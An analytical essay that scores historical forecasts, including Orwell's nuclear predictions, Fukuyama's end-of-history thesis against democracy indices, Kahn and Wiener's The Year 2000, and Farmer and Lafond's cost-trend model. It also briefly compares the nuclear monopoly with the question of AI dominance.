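Anyone who forecasts that a decisive weapon will produce a single world power has to assume that the leader has enough of the weapon to compel everyone else, is willing to use it that way, and remains both able and willing until rivals submit. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States probably had too few bombs to meet the first condition. It never fully tested the second, because its government proposed international control and did not go to war when the Soviets refused, although the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise attacks. Those four years show that a country can have a monopoly on a terrible weapon without ruling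 the world, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if a country's lead were overwhelming.

### Orwell's armed peace

Orwell proposed a rule that cheap, simple weapons such as muskets and rifles favour ordinary people, while expensive ones such as tanks and battleships favour strong states. If atomic bombs had been as easy to make as alarm clocks, he thought, they might have ended national sovereignty or civilisation itself. But they seemed to require an enormous industrial effort, so only three or four countries could build them. Orwell thought these countries would most likely agree tacitly never to use the bombs against one another, and would continue to rule the world between them in a "peace that is no peace".

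He got the relations between nuclear powers right, and Russell got them wrong. But he predicted a good deal more than that.

| What Orwell expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years | It tested one in 1949 |
| Nuclear powers would not use the bomb against one another | None has, in 81 years |
| Three closed empires would form, the third under China | Two blocs formed; China became a great power decades later, largely through foreign trade |
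| A self-elected oligarchy would rule each empire | This was true of the Soviet Union and China, but not of the United States or most of western Europe |
| Oppressed peoples would lose all power to revolt | Dozens of colonies won independence, and eastern Europeans overthrew their governments in 1989 |
| Only slow changes in population could upset the balance | The Soviet Union broke up from within in 1991 |

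The first prediction was the common view of the time, as Orwell acknowledged, so he deserves little credit for it. The last is the most damaging, because he predicted an order that would continue indefinitely, and the stand-off he described lasted 46 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) makes the same criticism, that he did not ask what would happen if a super-state collapsed.

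His rule about weapons probably misled him. Atomic bombs deterred great powers from attacking each other, but did not make them much stronger against guerrillas or their own citizens. A government can't use an atomic bomb on its own capital to stop a demonstration, and the bombs were of little help to the United States in Vietnam or to the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

Orwell also made the mistake for which he later criticised Burnham. In 1945 he wrote that "the general drift is unmistakable", and that the world had been moving for decades towards the return of slavery. The following year, in "Second Thoughts", he predicted that an everlasting slave empire would either not arise or not last, and that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish. This second prediction was much closer to what happened, but he published it within about seven months of the first, and admirers who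 count only the second are choosing it with hindsight. The second prediction also had no date, so it would have counted as a success whether the regime fell in 1950 or 2050.

### Could survival have been luck?

Russell's defenders can reply that humanity was lucky. UnHerd (2021) describes the best-known near miss, in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had judged otherwise, but the incident shows that secure retaliation had not removed the danger of a mistake.

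Survival is still evidence about the risk of a ruinous war, although it is stronger against some estimates than others. If the risk had been 5.8 per cent in each of the 77 years since the Soviet test, the world would have had about a 1 per cent chance of avoiding such a war. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent the chance would have been 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it would have been 93 per cent. The absence of such a war since 1949 therefore counts heavily against the level of risk that Russell's deadline required, but it only about doubles the odds of a 0.1 per cent yearly risk relative to a 1 per cent risk.

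(There is a complication, which is that nobody would be left to do this sum if a war had killed everyone. This matters less than it might seem, because most of the wars that Russell feared would have left survivors to count them.)

Russell chose the end of the century as his deadline, and without one his forecast would be a much weaker claim. Treating the date as his only mistake would also overlook an outcome missing from his list, the indefinite survival of independent states. Treaties, better warning systems or calmer relations between rivals might make this possible by bringing the yearly risk of war close enough to zero. In *The Last Essay*, in 1967, Russell still thought it practically certain that the next serious war would exterminate humanity, but that is a forecast about what a war would do, and no such war has taken place.

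### The comparison with AI

Some writers on AI look to the American nuclear monopoly as a precedent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that the United States could in theory have used it to create a singleton, with itself at the top. He suggests that uncertainty, cost and the difficulty of coordinating people can hold back a human organisation in that position but might not hold back a superintelligent machine. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw on the later Cold War instead. They expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

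Bostrom's comparison is less informative because the American lead was not decisive. The comparison with deterrence is limited because nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only about twenty years after the first bomb, once each side could be sure of retaliating after an attack. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project would also need to know where the project is and how close it is to succeeding.

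## Fukuyama's 1989 claim that liberal democracy is the final form of government

By the summer of 1989, the stand-off that Orwell had expected to last indefinitely was ending. Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, was then a policy planner at the State Department. His essay *The End of History?* (1989), written for the journal The National Interest, suggested that the world might have reached "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of human government. He thought commentators had noticed the end of the Cold War but missed this larger change. He developed the argument in a book, *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992).

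### What Fukuyama claimed

By "history" Fukuyama meant roughly what the German philosopher Hegel had meant, a long contest between systems of ideas about how people should live together. Fukuyama thought this contest was over because nobody could still plausibly claim to have a better system than liberalism. His view allowed for some countries not becoming liberal democracies, as long as they stopped claiming to represent a higher form of society. He still expected terrorism, wars of national liberation and perhaps more ethnic violence.

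Fukuyama reached his conclusion by ruling out liberal democracy's rivals. Defeat in 1945 had discredited fascism, and Soviet and Chinese leaders were losing faith in communism. Islamic theocracy was a real alternative but had little appeal to non-Muslims. Most nationalist movements wanted independence from another group and had no wider plan for organising a society.

The book gave two reasons why history should lead to liberal democracy. The first starts from modern science, which accumulates and is hard to unlearn. Countries that master it win wars, so their rivals have to catch up. It also offers every country the same ways of getting rich, so industrial societies come to resemble one another, with big cities, educated workers and markets too complicated for central planners to run. But Fukuyama admitted that this explains only capitalism, since Imperial Germany and Meiji Japan industrialised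 very well without becoming liberal democracies.

Fukuyama explained the step from capitalism to democracy by the desire for recognition, meaning people's wish to have others acknowledge their worth. He traced this desire to *thymos*, Plato's word for the part of the soul that feels pride and anger. In Hegel's story, two men fight for prestige until one submits and becomes a slave. Neither is satisfied, since the slave gets no recognition and the master gets it only from someone he despises. Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy solves this problem because citizens recognise one another as equals with the same rights. He inferred that it has no internal conflict serious enough to bring it down, although he worried about people who want to be recognised as superior and about how dull a contented society might be.

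### What would refute it

Fukuyama qualified his claim heavily. He wrote that liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas and that its victory in the material world was incomplete, so a coup in one country does not count against the claim. He also wrote that nobody could rule out new ideologies suddenly appearing, and he ended by suggesting that centuries of boredom might restart history.

Fukuyama took seriously the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's view that history had ended in 1806, when Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena, because nobody could improve on the ideals of the French and American revolutions. That view is compatible with two world wars, Hitler and seven decades of Soviet communism, so it is hard to imagine what event in the next year could refute it.

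The thesis becomes testable once its claim about ideas is separated from its claim about governments. The claim about ideas can be stated as a forecast that no rival to liberal democracy will emerge by 2039, fifty years after the essay. Fukuyama's reasons for dismissing the rivals of his day suggest three conditions for a rival: its supporters present it as better for people everywhere, it governs at least one large state, and it wins mass support in countries with quite different cultures without conquering them. Communism in 1950 met all three. Iran's theocracy fails the third. China is large enough, and other governments borrow its methods of control, but no mass movement in Europe or Latin America is campaigning for rule by a Chinese-style party. This version of the forecast has held so far, with 13 years left.

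The claim about governments can be restated as a forecast that a larger share of the world would be democratic in 2025 than in 1989. Fukuyama gave no such figure or date. But he wrote that there were powerful reasons to believe the liberal ideal would govern the material world "in the long run", and 36 years seems long enough to expect some movement in that direction.

### Counting countries and counting people

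The V-Dem Institute asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of features of their politics. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The number of democracies had risen from 36 in 1975 to a peak of 95 in 2016. Some countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

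Nord and colleagues also score each country from 0 to 1 on how fully it is a liberal democracy, meaning one with working checks on the executive and equal civil liberties as well as fair elections. They average the scores in four ways, and only some of the averages show a more democratic world than in 1989.

| How countries are weighted | Level of democracy in 2025 | Compared with 1989 |
|---|---|---|
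| All equally | Same as in 1995 | Higher |
| By territory | Same as in 1989 | About the same |
| By population | Same as in 1978 | Lower |
| By size of economy | Lowest in over 50 years | Lower |

A forecaster who read Fukuyama in 1989 might have given a 90 per cent chance that the world would be more democratic by 2025. That forecast would have a Brier score of 0.01 if the judge counts countries equally and 0.81 if the judge counts people.

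Data from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, show a similar split. In 1989 it rated 60 of 167 states "Free", or 36 per cent. *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground* (Richter, 2026) reports that the share of countries rated Free has stayed at about 45 per cent since 2005. But the share of the world's people living in Free countries has fallen from 46 to 21 per cent over the past two decades, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

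Much of the difference comes from India. Our World in Data, using V-Dem's classification, finds that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for about four-fifths of that fall. V-Dem now classes it as an electoral autocracy, which means it holds elections, but they are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. If V-Dem reclassified India as a democracy, the number of democracies would rise only from 87 to 88, but the share of the world's people living in democracies would rise from 26 to about 44 per cent.

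Nord and colleagues prefer to count people rather than countries, arguing that democracy is rule by the people and that progress in the Seychelles does not make up for decline in India. Counting people is right for measuring how humanity lives. But counting countries has some merit as a test of Fukuyama's idea, because each country is a partly separate trial of whether liberal democracy attracts people and lasts. The population figure depends heavily on two countries, India and China, which together have about a third of the world's people.

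Even the country figures give little support to the word "final". Of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout the next two decades, according to Democracy Without Borders. That is an impressive record for a bad period, but it means that Free countries lost that status at a rate of about 0.7 per cent a year. At that rate, only about half of them would get through a century without a lapse. Fukuyama could reply that lapsed countries often come back, but a forecast that democracy will keep recovering is weaker than the claim that history has ended.

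### Huntington's reply

The political scientist Samuel Huntington answered Fukuyama in the next issue of the same journal, before the Berlin Wall fell. In *The Errors of Endism* (1989), he mocked a fashion for announcing that bad things were ending. He accepted that communism had lost its appeal but denied that this meant liberalism had won for good.

Huntington's reasons were mostly historical. Ideas that look dead can revive. Economists in the 1950s favored planning over free markets, but by the 1980s they had reversed that preference. Believers in the same creed can also fight one another, as Europe's Christians did for a century and a half after 1500. He argued that new problems would prompt new ideologies, because people with power and wealth will always want a theory that justifies keeping what they have. He also doubted that the Soviet Union and China, which had more than a quarter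 of the world's population, had really accepted liberal democracy.

He accused Fukuyama of treating the mood of the moment as permanent, which is close to Orwell's complaint about Burnham. He pointed out that democracy had spread in waves, with reversals in the 1920s and 1930s and again in the 1960s and 1970s. If the pattern held, some of the countries that had become democratic since 1974 were likely to return to authoritarian rule.

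Fukuyama and Huntington disagreed on some points specific enough to judge. Fukuyama wrote that Chinese expansionism had "virtually disappeared" and found it hard to believe that Chinese students returning from the West would accept China being left out of Asia's move towards democracy. Huntington replied that Chinese expansionism had yet to appear, pointing out that Britain, Germany, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union had all expanded as they industrialised. China has since become far more assertive, especially in the South China Sea, and V-Dem places it among the least democratic countries in the world. Huntington did better here, although China has not fought a major war since he wrote.

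Fukuyama also expected large-scale conflict between states to become less likely, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is evidence against that prediction. But he wrote that the Soviet Union could still turn to ultranationalism, and he thought neither Russia nor China was likely to become a liberal society in the foreseeable future. Critics who cite the two countries' governments as proof that he was naive tend to leave this out.

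Huntington's forecast of democratic reversals was less successful than it looks, because he gave no date and the number of democracies kept growing, with some interruptions, until 2016. Someone who relied on it in 1990 would have underestimated democracy for about 25 years. His warning that communism might not be "out for all time" is at least as hard to refute as any of Fukuyama's claims.

### The case that Fukuyama was right

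Fukuyama has complained for 37 years, with some justice, that millions of people "never read beyond my title", as he put it in a Prospect interview about his 2026 memoir. His defenders say that critics keep refuting a claim he did not make. The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* argues that no serious competitor to liberal democracy has captured people's imagination in 35 years, and that where it has faltered, its own failings are to blame.

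V-Dem's figures give this defence some support. Of the 92 autocracies that Nord and colleagues count, 57 are electoral autocracies. Most autocrats still hold elections, which suggests that they have no better way to justify their rule. But the number of closed autocracies, which don't hold meaningful elections for their top leaders, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

There is also a credible argument that people exaggerate democracy's decline. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) found that the share of countries that are democracies was at or near an all-time high, and that the rate of backsliding was no worse than expected from the historical record. That share has since slipped but remains far above its 1970s level.

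The problem with this defence is that a democracy can decay without any rival ideology. An elected leader can weaken the courts, the legislature and the press while claiming to speak for the people, and Fukuyama had already ruled out ordinary nationalism as a competitor. Nord and colleagues find that the United States ceased to be a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, after the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in a single year. They still class the country as an electoral democracy. Because this decline did not require a theory of government with universal appeal, Fukuyama's claim about ideas can survive while fewer and fewer people live under liberal democracy. Readers can therefore learn rather little from its survival about how people will be governed.

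### The concession about science

In 1999, Fukuyama still held that liberal democracy and markets were the only viable options for modern societies, but he had come to see continuing scientific progress as the serious weakness in his claim. He wrote that history could not end "as long as modern natural science has no end" (quoted in *History Begins Again*, The Wilson Quarterly). He expected biotechnology to change human nature within a few generations, and made this the subject of his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002).

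The concession is serious because the argument from recognition assumes a fixed human nature. Liberal democracy is supposed to be final because it satisfies people as they are. If parents could buy their children greater intelligence, or a government could breed or drug its citizens into obedience, a different order might suit the resulting population. Fukuyama observed in Walker's interview *AGI and the Recommencement of History* that labour camps and propaganda had failed to make people compliant because human nature resisted them, but future rulers may have better tools. He also thinks that equal rights would be hard to defend if people came to accept that there were different categories of human being.

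In the same interview he went further and said that technology in general drives history, so political forms will keep changing as long as technology does. In the 1989 essay, by contrast, he insisted that ideas drive history and criticised people who explained politics by material causes. His later view also makes the original forecast conditional, so that liberal democracy is the final form of government if technology stops changing. Hardly anyone expects that, so Fukuyama has in effect withdrawn the claim that liberal democracy is permanent, but he still holds that it has no good rival today.

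### Garfinkel's question

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asks in "Is Democracy a Fad?" (2021) what happens if technology removes the conditions that made democracy possible. He points out that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years and that democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Trends of that length often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe both faded after a couple of centuries.

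His explanation of the recent rise draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Elites dislike democracy because voters may take their wealth, but they accept it when they fear a revolt more. Before industrialisation, most wealth was in land, which peasants could divide up and farm about as well as before. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial employers also gained from some of what voters wanted, such as schools that produced skilled workers. Meanwhile, refusing reform became more dangerous because workers lived close together in cities, served in mass armies and could stop production by striking.

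Garfinkel argues that full automation would undo most of this. If machines do all the work, strikes would no longer threaten anyone, and if machines can also suppress protests, neither would revolts. Schools would no longer make elites richer. A large population living on welfare payments might demand radical redistribution, which would give the owners of the machines more reason to fear elections. He pictures democracy as flourishing in the period between industrialisation and automation.

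He gave an 80 per cent chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years than do today, assuming at least a million people still exist then and largely govern themselves. He later lowered this to 65 per cent and called the figure mostly made up. The forecast would be hard to score because he estimates today's share at anything from 10 to 50 per cent, depending on the definition.

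The base rate is also weaker evidence against Fukuyama's claim than it looks. Many anthropologists believe that hunter-gatherers, who account for most of the human past, often made decisions by consensus, so dictatorship may be typical of farming states and not of people in general. Some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer than two centuries. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory does not explain why India became a democracy while it was still poor and China stayed a dictatorship as it grew rich. Garfinkel accepts that the theory leaves many cases unexplained, and that automation could help democracy in some ways. Elites in a very rich world might mind redistribution less, and machines could protect vote counts, though they could protect a dictatorship just as well.

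Fukuyama rejects the premise. He told Walker that human desires have no limit, so people will always find useful work, and that they get their dignity from working. But endless desires do not guarantee anyone a wage if machines can satisfy them more cheaply. The argument from recognition has a similar gap, because people without work would presumably still want others to treat them as equals but would have less power to insist on it.

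States that rely on oil revenue are a rough test of Garfinkel's argument, because their rulers depend less on taxing what their citizens produce. The Gulf monarchies, which are among the most autocratic countries in the world, fit the argument well, but Norway does not. It was a democracy long before it found oil in the 1960s, and Nord and colleagues rank it among the three most democratic countries today. Perhaps a well-established democracy can survive the loss of the conditions that helped to create it. But Garfinkel is asking what would happen if machines replaced workers, soldiers and police, which oil has never done in Norway.

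## "The Year 2000" and other technology forecasts that have been scored

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts for the last third of the century. Kahn had been a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, the think tank where he and Wiener worked. Their book covers both inventions and relations between states, so readers can compare how well the same forecasters predicted technology and politics over the same period.

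### A hundred innovations

The easiest part of the book to score is its list of a hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000. The list includes lasers, pocket telephones, human hibernation, and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each of the hundred items from 1 (best) to 5. Grades 1 and 2 were for innovations that had materialised, 3 was for those that might still come, and 4 and 5 were for forecasts that were wrong. About 45 items passed, with an average grade of 2 or better. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the experts gave their highest ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting and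 lasers, and their lowest to hibernation (listed twice), nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence.

Forecasts of innovations that arrived late did not count as correct. The list includes reusable rocket boosters and effective weight control, and those two forecasts look much better in 2026 than they did at the turn of the century.

Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation a "great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. They might have meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations would arrive, or only that each of those 90 to 95 had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of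 five. That allows probabilities of up to 83 per cent for the less likely list, so those for the main list should be higher. If they gave every item on the main list 90 per cent and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent throughout. Even at 65 per cent for each item, the score would have been 0.29.

Albright divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50 per cent. He suggests that the computing forecasts did better because computing followed a steady trend that was already visible in 1967. Falling costs let more people innovate, which kept the trend going.

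That is plausible, but the scoring also favoured fields that moved quickly. A forecast that something will be in use by 2000 is still true if it arrives in 1975, so forecasters who underestimate how fast a field will move tend to score well in it. The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, concluded that anyone projecting past rates of change from 1966 would have expected too much of materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles, as the Hudson Institute did, and too little only of electronics. The 80 per cent therefore partly reflects how fast electronics advanced, not only how well Kahn and Wiener foresaw it. Kay also notes that automated grocery and department stores, another item on the list, had become technically feasible but people did not want them.

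### The standard world

Kahn and Wiener set out their political expectations in *The Next Thirty-Three Years* (Daedalus, 1967). They extended long-running trends, such as economic growth and the spread of literacy, to 2000 and left out dramatic events. They called the result the "standard world" and considered it the least improbable future they could describe. They warned that it would be very surprising if 33 years passed without many political and technological surprises. The standard world is therefore closer to a baseline than to a forecast, but it can still be compared with what happened.

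| | Standard world in 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 6.4 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| Population of China | 1.3 billion | About 1.26 billion |
| Population of the United States | 320 million | About 281 million |
| Soviet Union | A fairly rich state of 350 million people | Broke up in 1991 |
| Germany | Two states | United in 1990 |
| Czechoslovakia | Still one state | Split in 1993 |
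| Yugoslavia | Still one state | Began to break up in 1991, with a series of wars |
| Pakistan | 230 million people, including what is now Bangladesh | Bangladesh became independent in 1971 |

The population figures are good, especially since continuing the trend of the 1960s would have given 7.2 billion. The economic projections were less accurate. Kahn and Wiener estimated that American output in 2000 would be between just under $1,500 billion and nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 prices, with their best estimate close to the top. Output roughly tripled, to about $2,200 billion, which is inside the range but far below the best estimate.

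Kahn and Wiener's worst mistake was about the Soviet Union, which they expected to lose some ground relative to other powers but not to disappear. Two of their eight variations on the standard world had an "eroded" communist movement, but in all eight they assumed that the ten major powers, including the Soviet Union, would develop roughly as projected. They expected only a few minor changes to the borders of established states. Contemporary reviews give the same impression. Kiang (1968), in *New books*, reports that they expected the Soviet Union to equal or overtake the United States in weaponry. Kirkus Reviews' *Toward the Year 2000* reports that they thought East Germany would become more legitimate.

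They were also wrong about China. They thought it unlikely, or at best an open question, that China would regain its historical standing, and they listed an economy growing at 10 per cent a year among the surprises their projection ruled out. China's economy grew at close to that rate for the last two decades of the century.

Kahn and Wiener had good evidence that a projection without surprises would go wrong. In the same article they listed the main events of 1900–1933 and 1933–1966, including two world wars, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of fascism and the end of most colonial empires. They admitted that someone speculating in 1900 or 1933 probably would not have predicted most of these. They still assumed that nothing comparable would happen between 1967 and 2000. This history gave them strong reason to doubt that every major state would survive, though they could not have used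 it to predict which one would collapse.

*The Year 2000* got some important things right. None of its eight variations included a large war between the main powers, and it described a world government as unlikely even in the early twenty-first century. It also correctly predicted Japan's further rise. Fewer than half of its technology forecasts were right, but its political mistakes did more damage. A wrong forecast about hibernation hardly affects the other 99 items on the list, whereas the end of the Soviet Union also invalidated the book's assumptions about eastern Europe, the arms race and the ranking of the great powers.

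### What counts as a success

Later researchers scored larger collections of forecasts and got accuracy rates ranging from 14 to 76 per cent. Much of the difference comes from their rules for counting a forecast as correct.

Fye and colleagues (2013) collected forecasts that gave a year for some technological event. They counted a forecast as successful if the error was no more than 30 per cent of the horizon, which allowed an error of three years for a forecast made ten years ahead and six years for one made 20 years ahead. Kott and Perconti (2018) report the results in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. For horizons of up to ten years, 38 or 39 per cent of the forecasts succeeded, but for horizons of 11 years or more only 14 per cent did, even though the rule allowed them larger errors. Of the nine features of a forecast that Fye and colleagues examined,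 only the horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were better at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen.

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, used a more lenient rule. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, and in 2018 asked ten senior Army scientists to judge them. A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the developed world, someone had built and tested a complete system, put it on sale, or started using it even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

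The two results conflict less than they appear to. Suppose that in 1995 someone forecast a guided mortar round for 2020 and an army tested one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the forecast was off by 15 years and they would allow only seven and a half. Kott and Perconti's rule makes sense for an army deciding what to research, but it is a poor test of whether forecasters can date an invention.

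Kott and Perconti made other choices that also helped the forecasters. They left out statements too vague to judge, and they did not count technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them, which they acknowledge is a serious omission. But they also removed qualifications such as "if research makes enough progress" and treated every statement as a plain assertion, which could have hurt the forecasters.

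Like Albright, they found that forecasts about information technology did better. Forecasts about sensors, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons for targets in direct view did worst, at 0.50, partly because the nine forecasts in that group included contradictory ones. Two predicted laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and two others predicted that neither weapon would be available on ground or air platforms. Opposite forecasts average 0.5 whichever one is right. Leaving out those four would raise the average for all physical technologies only slightly, from 0.65 to about 0.67, still well below the average for information technology.

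A score is more informative when researchers know how well guessing would have done. In one study that Kott and Perconti cite, forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur within 30 years and that the other nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the result is modest evidence of skill. A score of 0.76 on a list of mostly positive forecasts could reflect more skill or less, depending on how many of the weapons were already under development.

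### Seven reasons for caution

Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins (2018), a follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues, to learn how far it could rely on forecasts made ten or more years ahead. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser describes the plan to score at least 400 long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser chose sources from between about 1965 and 2007 whose authors seemed to have worked hard, knew their subject and were writing for serious readers. Mullins registered the design in advance and released the data, including the evidence for each judgment.

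The scoring still produced some odd results, because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, a forecaster correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. In 1978, another forecaster predicted that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5 per cent, but the forecast counted as a failure because the rate had reached 55 per cent in 1985, five years early, and a 12-year forecast could be at most 3.6 years out. A forecast that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000 has no date of first occurrence. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thinks others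 could judge its forecasts again by different methods.

Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why it is hard to learn much from old forecasts. Many are too vague to judge, and even precise ones can be hard to check because nobody collected the right data. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Researchers usually have no baseline, such as a poll from the time or a simple extrapolation, to show which forecasts were easy. The forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check them. Few studies can establish why some forecasts did better than others. Old forecasts may also differ too much from the ones people want to make today.

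Vagueness is the easiest of these problems to see. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Even a precise forecast needs a rule for how close is close enough. A 1972 forecast predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was false. But the concentration reached 380 around 2005, only five years late on a 28-year forecast, which counts as a success under the 30 per cent rule.

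Who judges a forecast matters most when its wording is loose. Albright's eight experts differed greatly over how many of the hundred innovations had occurred. They agreed fairly well about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

The grading of Ray Kurzweil's predictions is a more extreme case. Kurzweil, an American inventor, made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he graded them himself and found 78 per cent entirely correct and only 2 or 3 per cent wrong. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later recruited volunteers to grade the book's predictions for 2009. They judged a little over two-fifths true or weakly true, and about as many false or weakly false. Kurzweil and the volunteers were judging against the same events, so most of the gap must come from how they read the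 predictions and how much credit they gave for near misses. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in reading them generously, but even disinterested judges need fixed criteria for their percentages to mean much.

Philip Tetlock's political forecasts, some of them for 25 years ahead, avoid most of these problems because he fixed the questions and possible answers in advance.

### Forecasting from cost trends

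Another way to avoid relying on judges is to forecast a quantity that people already measure. In a discussion in the same issue of Daedalus as Kahn and Wiener's article, the scientist Roger Revelle extended the existing trend in carbon dioxide and concluded that the air would contain about 25 per cent more of it in 2000 than in 1900. This was almost exactly right, but it is hard to know how far to trust such a trend.

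Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out an answer for the cost of technologies. Many costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A constant percentage fall becomes a straight line if one uses the logarithm of the cost. Farmer and Lafond treat this logarithm, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

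*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + *μ* + a random shock

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shocks have standard deviation *s* and are permanent, so a bad year raises the whole future path of costs instead of causing a temporary departure from a fixed line.

To forecast *t* years ahead, they take today's value and add *t* times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. The variance of the error is then roughly

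*s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The term *t* comes from the new shocks that will accumulate over the forecast horizon. The term *t*²/*m* comes from estimating the drift from only *m* years of data. An error in the estimated yearly change grows in proportion to the horizon, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of the horizon. More data reduces the second term but not the first.

If *s* is 0.15 and *t* and *m* are both 20 years, the variance is 0.0225 × 40 = 0.9, and the standard deviation is about 0.95. Because these are logarithms, a cost one standard deviation from the forecast is higher or lower by a factor of about 2.6. With only five years of data, the factor would be about 4.5.

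These numbers are realistic for solar panels, for which Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and shocks of 0.15. Over 20 years, the central forecast would be that the price falls to about 14 per cent of its starting level, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 5 to 35 per cent. An investor could infer that panels will probably become much cheaper, but not by how much.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from various dates in the past, using only the preceding six years of data each time. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large. Shocks tend to run in the same direction for a while, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model fitted well. The same correction would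 increase the factor in the example above from 2.6 to about 3.6. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was also some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

The test was a little easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become two or three times as expensive. They needed the complete record to know which ones to drop, and someone forecasting from the early years of nuclear power would not have known to exclude it. But experts also did badly on nuclear power, and for several decades their forecasts of American costs were too low by about a factor of three.

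The model also helps to explain why forecasters did so well on computing. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. For a 20-year forecast from 20 years of data, their estimates imply that the cost of milk should fall by about a third, with a standard deviation of about 13 per cent, and the cost of a transistor should fall by a factor of about 22,000, with a standard deviation of a factor of 4.6. The transistor forecast is far less precise in percentage terms, but the expected fall is so large that even a big error leaves transistors thousands of times cheaper. A forecast that businesses will use computers widely by 2000 needs only a fall of that size, so it can succeed even if the price estimate is poor.

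In 2013 solar panels cost 82 cents per watt. Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, reaching about 15 cents in 2030, with roughly a 5 per cent chance that it would not have fallen at all by then. The price fell considerably faster than that, and by 2024 Chinese panels were selling for around 10 cents per watt, already below the central forecast for 2030.

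Researchers have tried to improve on trends by adding more information. Wright's law, for example, relates a product's cost to the total amount ever made instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is not very surprising, because the two methods give much the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate.

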